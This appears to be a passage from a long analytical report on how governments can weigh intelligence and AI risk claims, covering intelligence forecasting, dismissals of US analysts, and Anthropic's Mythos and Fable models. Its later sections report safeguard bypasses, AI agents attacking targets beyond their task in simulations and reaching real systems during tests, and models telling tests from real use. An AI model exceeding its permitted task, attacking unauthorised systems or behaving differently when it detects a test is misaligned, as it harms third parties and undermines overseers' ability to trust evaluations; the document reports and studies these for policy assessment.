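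In a 2016 review, the Director's office found that 87% of the agencies' forecasts were accurate, compared with about 56% for the Office of Naval Intelligence. But the reviewers called 45% of judgements unclear. The figures cover a single period, so they cannot show whether accuracy has improved since Iraq.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability, and outside experts later recorded what happened. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

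The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as their forecasts implied. The typical gap between forecast and frequency was around 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. The correction that worked best raised a 75% forecast to 90%. They were most underconfident on difficult and important questions, whereas the American analysts of 2002 had been far too sure about Iraq.

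Mandel and Barnes had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to score. They contrast their results with an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts did much worse. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) worry in *Judging political judgment* that the comparison is unfair because the two groups answered different questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found similar accuracy in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely", and no sign that easy questions explained it. These studies show that government analysts can forecast well, but they cover only one small country's service, which was not trying to build support for a war, and they do not compare analysts before and after a reform.

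Researchers can test some of the reforms directly. The 2004 act led US agencies to require structured techniques, set procedures meant to counter bias. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list the possible explanations, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence in favour of any of them.

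Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British analysts an invented case and asked them to estimate the chance that a captured man belonged to each of four tribes. Half of them, chosen at random, had just learned the technique and had to use it. Their estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the trained analysts' added up to 177% on average, and the others' to 154%.

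The researchers then adjusted everyone's figures to add up to 100% and averaged them, which cut the error by 61%. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, but only averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the notes of the same 50 people and found that only one of the 25 trained analysts had scored the evidence consistently.

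Other trials did find gains. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), less than an hour of training in avoiding bias improved forecasts by 6 to 11% in tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports better accuracy with a different technique. The choice of technique therefore matters, but in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that US agencies do not systematically evaluate the ones they use. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Tetlock think that other countries copied the American techniques because of who endorsed them, without evidence that they worked.

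For a foreign government, the main benefit of the reforms is the record they leave. An assessment that describes its sources and explains why a judgement changed is easier to question, even if it is no more accurate than earlier ones.

### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

An accurate assessment can still fail to persuade. In August 2013 the British government published a letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, who judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had carried out a chemical attack near Damascus. The letter came closer than the 2002 dossier to what Butler had wanted, because readers could see the committee's own judgement. Parliament voted against military action the same day. Prime Minister David Cameron said that Iraq had poisoned the well of public opinion. UN inspectors soon confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin, though they had no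 mandate to say who had used it.

The American and British warnings about Ukraine were a larger test. In early December 2021, American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, and gave them satellite photographs. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician and said Moscow was considering him as a puppet leader, which he denied. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and would attack Kyiv. Russia invaded six days later.

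France and Germany doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine. Germany's foreign intelligence chief was in Kyiv when the attack began and had to leave by road. Both countries could see the Russian troops, so they disagreed with Washington mainly about what Putin intended. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and damaging the economy, so he had his own reason to play them down. American newspapers named 16 February as a likely invasion date, and Russian officials mocked them when it passed without an attack.

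Iraq gave people another reason to doubt the American warning of a Russian invasion. On 17 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council that earlier American intelligence had proved wrong, but said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. His argument about motive was reasonable, because the Bush administration had used its claims about Iraq to support an invasion it wanted, while Biden had little to gain from inventing a Russian one.

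The warnings were right, and the European services that had doubted them looked bad. The head of French military intelligence lost his job within weeks. But American agencies were not reliable on every question about the war. Most of them expected Kyiv to fall within 72 hours, according to The Bulwark's *I've Seen People Misuse Intelligence Before. It Never Ends Well*. They had good information about Russia's plans but misjudged how well both armies would fight. The French were wrong about Putin's decision but right about how much he would lose by going to war.

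The backlash against an American accusation in the 2024 survey of four countries suggests that the success of the invasion warnings did not restore trust everywhere. The warnings also provided little evidence about whether American analysts could contradict a president, because Biden accepted what they told him.

### Dismissals and cuts since 2025

In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed it was to justify deporting alleged members under a wartime law. Joe Kent, then chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for rewriting so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion and noted that the FBI partly disagreed. The text became public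 in early May through a records request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had written the leaked estimate that the June bombing had set Iran back by only months. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him. *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, says he apparently lost his post more because the estimate contradicted the administration than because it leaked. That is plausible but unproven, since Hegseth also dismissed two naval officers that day who had no part in the estimate. Other analysts cannot be sure of the motive either, and may become more cautious whatever it was.

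Gabbard also announced that month that she would cut her office by more than 40%, calling it bloated and inefficient. Critics in both parties had long complained that it duplicated other agencies' work, so the cuts alone are not evidence of political pressure. *How the National Security Council typically functions* (Treverton, 2026) reports that the White House had already cut the council's staff by half, to about 150. The stated aim was to streamline the council, which brings together the president's main advisers. Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council under President Obama, adds that the Director now attends the security council's meetings only when needed.

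Bill Pulte, a housing official, became acting Director of National Intelligence in June 2026. Lawmakers in both parties questioned his qualifications (Reed, 2026, *Pulte takes over as acting DNI as bipartisan lawmakers question his qualifications*). When asked whether Pulte had the national security experience for the job, Trump said he did because he was "smart" (CBS News, *Trump says Bill Pulte won't be director of national intelligence permanently*). Within a week Pulte had removed about 50 people, both career staff and political appointees (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, took the appointment as a sign that the office might be turning to more political work.

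Jay Clayton has been Director since August. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump has also made him acting head of cybersecurity policy and "AI czar", a role that coordinates the government's approach to AI. He now oversees assessments of foreign AI threats and coordinates the policies that those assessments might support or undermine. In November he said that widespread computer outages were neither coordinated nor the work of a foreign state. He may well be right, but an official responsible for cyber defence has a reason to say this whether or not it is true.

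Fear of dismissal makes an agency's warnings less informative. Suppose that fear leads the interested source in the earlier example to warn of 98% of real dangers and 85% of unreal ones, instead of 90% and 60%. A warning then raises belief in the danger from 0.30 to only 0.33, rather than 0.39. But a denial now lowers it to 0.05, rather than 0.10, because few people would risk their jobs to write one without good evidence.

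### Did the agencies or the president fail over Iran?

American analysts did write such assessments in 2026, months after the dismissals, but Trump went to war anyway. The National Intelligence Council judged that even a large attack would probably not bring down Iran's government, and Gabbard's written testimony recorded no effort to rebuild the enrichment plants.

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* blames President Trump. It argues that the agencies did their job but that he preferred people who made war sound easy, a failure it calls "permission capture". In February 2026 Netanyahu told him that Iran's military could be shattered quickly and that its government might then collapse. CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called regime change "farcical", and General Dan Caine, the top military officer, set out the risks without recommending for or against war. The essay rejects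 the defence that Trump made a reasonable choice between competing views, because most of his senior security officials dismissed regime change outright.

Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* blames the institutions as well. An estimate that regime change was unlikely should have forced the administration to choose a narrower aim, but officials kept giving several incompatible ones. The article attributes this partly to cuts at the National Security Council, whose staff normally make departments confront such contradictions. It also notes that American governments ignored warnings about the occupation of Iraq, long before Trump.

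Trump's account of his meetings fits both explanations. Asked in March 2026 whether his advisers spoke their minds, he said, "I let them speak their mind, and they do", and added that he convinced them all to do it his way. A president is entitled to overrule his advisers, and the reported objections were mainly about whether the war would topple Iran's government rather than whether Iran was dangerous.

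The evidence supports Just Security's main point that analysts could still reach unwelcome conclusions in early 2026. But outsiders learned of many of these conclusions only through leaks, and Gabbard left the enrichment finding out of her Senate speech. The essay also accepts that the agencies are under growing pressure to agree with the president. Pulte's removals came later, so the record on Iran is weaker evidence of how free the analysts are now.

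### Signs that a foreign government can look for

Published dissents are one sign that assessors are free to disagree. In March 2021 the US agencies published their joint assessment that China had not tried to influence the 2020 election result. They included the dissent of a senior cyber analyst who thought China had taken some steps against Trump, so readers could see who disagreed and why. A lack of dissent from one report proves little, since no agency dissented from the false claims about Iraqi germ weapons. But if an agency publishes no dissents for years on subjects that divide outside experts, it is probably suppressing or hiding them.

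Assessments that embarrass the leader are most informative when the government publishes them itself, as the Bush administration did with the 2007 estimate on Iran. A leak shows that someone wrote the unwelcome judgement, but also that the government did not want others to read it.

A government judging a risk assessment can easily track what happens to the responsible officials over the next year or two. Thomas Fingar, who was responsible for the 2007 estimate, stayed in his post for another year under the president whose policy it had damaged. The council's acting chairman in 2025 lost his job about a week after an unwelcome assessment became public.

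It can also ask whether the same person is responsible for both the assessment and the policy, and whether an ombudsman or inspector can report to the legislature without the leader's permission.

Government bodies that test AI models show few of these signs so far. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the limits on chip exports. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates". The finding may be correct, but because it suited him, it is little evidence that the centre could have published the opposite.

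That December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tried. This was unwelcome to the companies, which the institute relies on for early access to models. But the institute belongs to a department that wants to attract AI investment and to make voters feel protected, so it is hard to say whether the finding embarrassed ministers. It would be a better test of the assessors' freedom to disagree if they reported that a danger was smaller than the government had said, or that a restricted model was safe to share, and still had their jobs a year later.

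## Checking an AI risk claim, and where the comparison with weapons inspection fails

The weapons claims that were eventually settled concerned an object in a particular place, such as a reactor in Syria or centrifuge parts on a ship. The weapons work had left lasting traces, such as the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors sampled in Iran long after the equipment had gone. Someone the claimant did not control also got close enough to look. Where both the object and its traces were gone, as at Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, the claim remained in dispute.

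An AI model is a large file of numbers. Copies can be stored in several data centres at once, and a criminal who uses one to plan an attack leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. An inspector who found the file would still have to run it to learn what the model could do. But a tester with permission to run it can learn a good deal in a few days, which no inspector managed with a reactor. How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of claim.

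### What would confirm or refute each kind of claim

Between capability claims and outcome claims lie two other kinds, about how much a model helps attackers and about what it does without instructions.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can break into a company's network | Outsiders run it and it succeeds on tasks it has not seen before | Skilled testers with plenty of computing power keep failing |
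| Help to attackers | A novice with the model can do an expert's work | Novices with the model clearly outperform similar novices without it | A large trial finds little difference |
| Behaviour | The model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for | It does so in tests or in real use | It hardly ever does so in tests it cannot recognize as tests |
| Outcome | Releasing the model will cause a wave of attacks | Attacks rise after release, and investigators trace them to such models | Such models spread widely and attacks do not rise, even against people who took no precautions |

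Evidence for one kind of claim may provide little support for another. A model might write a break-in program but help few attackers, because criminals could already buy that program. Or it might help many attackers whom ordinary defences then stop. Restrictions usually depend on the outcome claim, but claimants mostly offer evidence about capability, because that is what they can test.

One success in a capability test is enough to show that a model can do something, but it is also harder to show that a model can't, because a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing power.

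### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organizations so that they could repair their software first. It did not plan a general release. It warned that similar models would soon spread, with possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. It also called the new capabilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. That policy would suit an American AI company, and the rest of the warning could be true without justifying it.

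The technical evidence came out the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash or take over a computer. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

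Outsiders could examine the OpenBSD flaw because its maintainers had fixed it. More than 99% of what Mythos had found was still unfixed, and Anthropic withheld those details because publishing them would have helped attackers. It did publish hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that produces the same string. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can check it against the hash and confirm that the company already had it in April. The hash does not show that the flaw is real or serious, but an intelligence service could use the same method to prove that it had not rewritten its evidence after the event.

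### What British testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on separate puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

AISI also told Mythos to take over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

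The network was an easy target because AISI gave the model access at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. Mythos failed on a second network that imitated an industrial plant, but AISI did not treat this as proof that the model could not attack industrial machinery, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the machinery. Its scores were also still rising when it reached AISI's computing limit.

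In May AISI retested a newer version of Mythos. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April, and the industrial network in 3 of 10, the first successes there. With so few attempts, the rise on the company network could be luck, but the successes on the industrial network are harder to explain that way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos in April. By then AISI's own puzzles had become too easy to separate the best models. Mythos solved the six longest, which take human experts eight hours or more, on every try.

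AISI then built harder networks. The hardest had stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. However, a setup error had given the model a head start, and again no security team was watching.

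AISI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, so the result measures what someone could do with a stolen copy, or with an equally good model from a careless developer. It is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do, but it bears out Anthropic's forecast that other companies would soon have such models.

### How large an advance Mythos was

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. People who had concluded that the two models were equally good were looking at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models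 scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations recorded serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of access to the model for this work, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on it. The security company AISLE claimed that even small models that anyone can download recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker if the testers first picked out the right piece of code, because much of the work is finding that code.

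The best counter-evidence comes from curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This suggests that Mythos adds little where people have already used other AI tools thoroughly, though one scan of an unusually well-checked program can't show that the model is weak.

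The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued that the latest models had improved in line with long-term trends, without a sudden jump. Its example was a test of general software engineering, so it could be right about that and Epoch AI could still be right about exploits. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

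Schneier's first point seems too strong. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports. But XBOW also found that GPT-5.5, when given more time, often did as well or better for less money.

His complaint about missing details was fair, and later figures only partly answered it. In May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked them and judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be that serious. If the lower rate holds for all 6,202 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, nearly 3,900 are that serious, so the claim of "thousands" is probably true.

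Five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reported that Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger as high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, out of more than 26,000 that Anthropic said it had. Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, therefore questioned the claim that over 90% were real. Definitions explain part of the gap, because Anthropic's glossary lets a "true positive" include a flaw that someone else had already reported or one that the maintainers decline to fix. The small number of repairs is also weak evidence that the flaws were false, since volunteers can repair only so many. But Garrity could not reconcile the 202 repairs in the ledger with the 421 on Anthropic's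 dashboard.

| Part of the claim | Who checked | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos writes exploits far better than earlier models | AISI, Epoch AI | Confirmed |
| It can attack a network without human help | AISI | Confirmed for weakly defended networks |
| It found thousands of serious flaws | Outside firms, some maintainers | Probably true, though it often overrated their severity |
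| It is much better than other models at finding flaws | XBOW, curl's maintainers | Unclear |
| Other developers would soon match it | AISI | Confirmed |
| The spread of such models could cause severe harm | Nobody could test this in advance | Open |

### Attacks since April

Early figures on attacks were reassuring. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the same rate as for all flaws. CyberScoop thought it was too soon to draw conclusions because Project Glasswing had started only in April. The figure also covers only disclosed flaws, whereas Anthropic had warned about flaws that attackers would find themselves.

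In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were then fixing record numbers of flaws, but experts had not seen a matching rise in the number attackers exploited. Three weeks later the centre said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they used was new, and ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

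This is decent evidence that AI is making attacks more common, but much weaker evidence for restricting access to models like Mythos, because the attackers used cheap ones. A government could accept the centre's finding and still doubt that denying a frontier model to its own hospitals and banks would make anyone safer.

### Measuring help to attackers

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. There was no comparison group, as there would be in a controlled trial. The most informative controlled trials so far have been in biology, where people fear that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

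Active Site, an American research group, ran such a trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the full set of core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells (69% against 55%). Chance could explain all of these differences.

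When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. This makes a tenfold effect very unlikely but does not rule out a doubling. In another trial, by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices solving biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate with a model as without one. Novices can evidently get knowledge of what to do from a model more easily than the skill to do it at a laboratory bench.

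These trials are the right kind of evidence for claims about how much AI helps attackers, but they are slow. The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at guiding a beginner through hands-on work. A claimant that cites an old trial as reassurance, or dismisses it as outdated without running another, has not shown how much current models help.

### What a system does without instructions

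Testers can also check claims about a model's own behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a security exercise in which other language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could reach. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its task and attacked targets it had no permission to touch, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Anyone with access can repeat such a comparison. However, a model may behave differently if it can tell that its surroundings are fake, which makes these tests less reliable.

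Accidents have supplied evidence without that weakness. According to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's own agents took "sustained action against real people" during a test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor them in real time. Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, a danger nuclear inspectors did not face when they took samples from a reactor.

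These incidents are strong evidence that AI systems sometimes exceed their instructions. It is less clear whether one could permanently escape human control. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to do so. But it said they were improving at relevant skills, such as working alone for long periods, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. It also found that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety. The report predates Mythos and the accidents of the summer, so its judgement about existing systems needs revising.

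The UN General Assembly created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025. Both bodies review published research and do not run tests, so if they agree about a danger, they may be relying on the same experiments.

### Why waiting may not settle the question

Inspectors could eventually find the fuel for Syria's reactor because Syria had already made it. A predicted AI catastrophe does not exist yet, and years without one are ambiguous evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster within a year. A year without disaster should lower its belief that the danger is real to 18%. But if precautions cut the 50% chance to 10%, the same year should lower its belief only to 28%. It is therefore hard to tell a successful precaution from a false alarm, and a claimant can always say that its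 precautions worked.

The Decoder reports that about 50 companies had early access to Mythos, while Anthropic shut out China and apparently the EU. Comparing software repaired through that access with similar software that nobody repaired can help check the warning. If attackers break into the repaired software much less often, the early access was worth having. If they seldom break into either, the warning was probably exaggerated.

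IAEA inspectors visit under a treaty, but AI testers need an invitation, and a tester who hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Foreign testers can also lose access overnight, as they did with two frontier models in June 2026. Results go out of date quickly too. Mythos failed to take over AISI's industrial network in April, but a later version with the same name succeeded in May, so a government that receives a test result needs to know which version was tested.

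Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked them to pause such research. In a joint statement on 5 December the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. Other countries also rely on cryptography, but they cannot tell from this how serious the weaknesses are, and the only foreign agency that knows about them, the NSA, has an interest in reading their messages. If a weakness could be exploited in practice, the companies could prove it without revealing the method by decoding a message that a foreign laboratory had encrypted for the test. A theoretical weakness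 would be harder to demonstrate safely.

### A model can be copied and retested

AI claims are easier to check than weapons claims in one respect, because the evidence can be preserved. Israel bombed the reactor at al-Kibar before any inspector saw it, and Iraq could not show inspectors weapons that it had secretly destroyed. A company can keep an exact copy of a model and let laboratories in several countries run it on their own tasks, as many times as they need to rule out luck. The laboratories can do this remotely, without receiving the file, though the company would have to switch off the model's safeguards for them.

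AISI checked much of Anthropic's capability claim within a month of the announcement. It used networks it had built itself, so it did not need to see the unpatched flaws that Anthropic was keeping secret. Testers could settle much of the remaining argument similarly by giving Mythos and an older model equal budgets and the same unexamined software.

Copying a model helps less in checking claims about its behaviour, because a model that detects one test may also detect repetitions of it. Copying does not help at all in checking the claim about outcomes, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without the model's release, and attacks cross borders too easily for one country to serve as a comparison for its neighbour. But a claimant who says only what a model can do has little excuse for refusing an outside test, which, unlike publishing intelligence, puts no secret source at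 risk.

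## Applying the steps to AI restrictions of 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the US government made a risk claim about an AI model that outsiders could have tested, but its order cut off their access to the model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations, for defending their software. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut out every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

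### What the government claimed about Fable

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal powers in his letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require an export licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the item. It can impose this licence requirement by sending a private letter to one company, with immediate effect.

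Neither power fitted the case well. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model, and the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the military-intelligence rule covers a defined set of countries, but Lutnick also shut out citizens of allied countries. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant, either. The weak legal basis does not make the danger less real, but Lutnick had to assert a risk from foreign military intelligence to use this rule, so his assertion is poor evidence that he had intelligence of one.

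The claim had four parts:

- Someone could get around Fable's safeguards.
- Doing so unlocked hacking abilities that other public models lacked.
- Foreign military intelligence services might use those abilities.
- Shutting out all foreigners would prevent this.

Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed. The dispute was mainly about whether it gave users capabilities that other models lacked. If it didn't, losing access to Fable would do little to hinder foreign spies.

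### One report and six callers

The evidence came from Amazon, whose researchers had found the bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one bypass, so a foreign government should have counted all six companies as a single source unless the others had run their own tests.

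In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter contained no details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order, and said the flaws Fable found in that report were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without any bypass. On 30 June, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so on this evidence China's military did not need Fable.

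Anthropic is also an interested party. It had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to call the problem minor. It also ran the comparison itself. The comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable did in Amazon's report, but not whether they could match what Fable might have done on harder targets with the same bypass. Administration officials said that the bypass gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said that it exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. A test on unfamiliar software could have settled the disagreement.

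The government's best argument was about the model's capabilities more than the bypass. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. British testers had already confirmed that an earlier Mythos model could take over a weakly defended network. If a model is that capable, a government might reasonably act on a small flaw in its safeguards before knowing the flaw's full extent. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given it 90 minutes to take the model down.

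Officials may also have had a reason they did not state. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. Trust had suffered after Anthropic added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties.

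If this is right, some officials wanted the measure before they had the evidence they later gave for it, as with Iraq. But their earlier reason was also about security and could have been a good one, so anyone who examined only the bypass might have been judging the wrong evidence. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the order.

### Who stood to gain, and who could object

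The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. In his favour, OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request two weeks later.

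The supply-chain label was an earlier risk claim by the same administration about the same company. In August a federal judge ruled against the label, writing of the government's evidence, "The record is slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A government weighing the next American claim about Anthropic can count this ruling against Washington, though the label came from the Pentagon, not the Commerce Department.

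Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning went against its own interest and is good evidence that the bypass was real. The warning is weaker evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous, because Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

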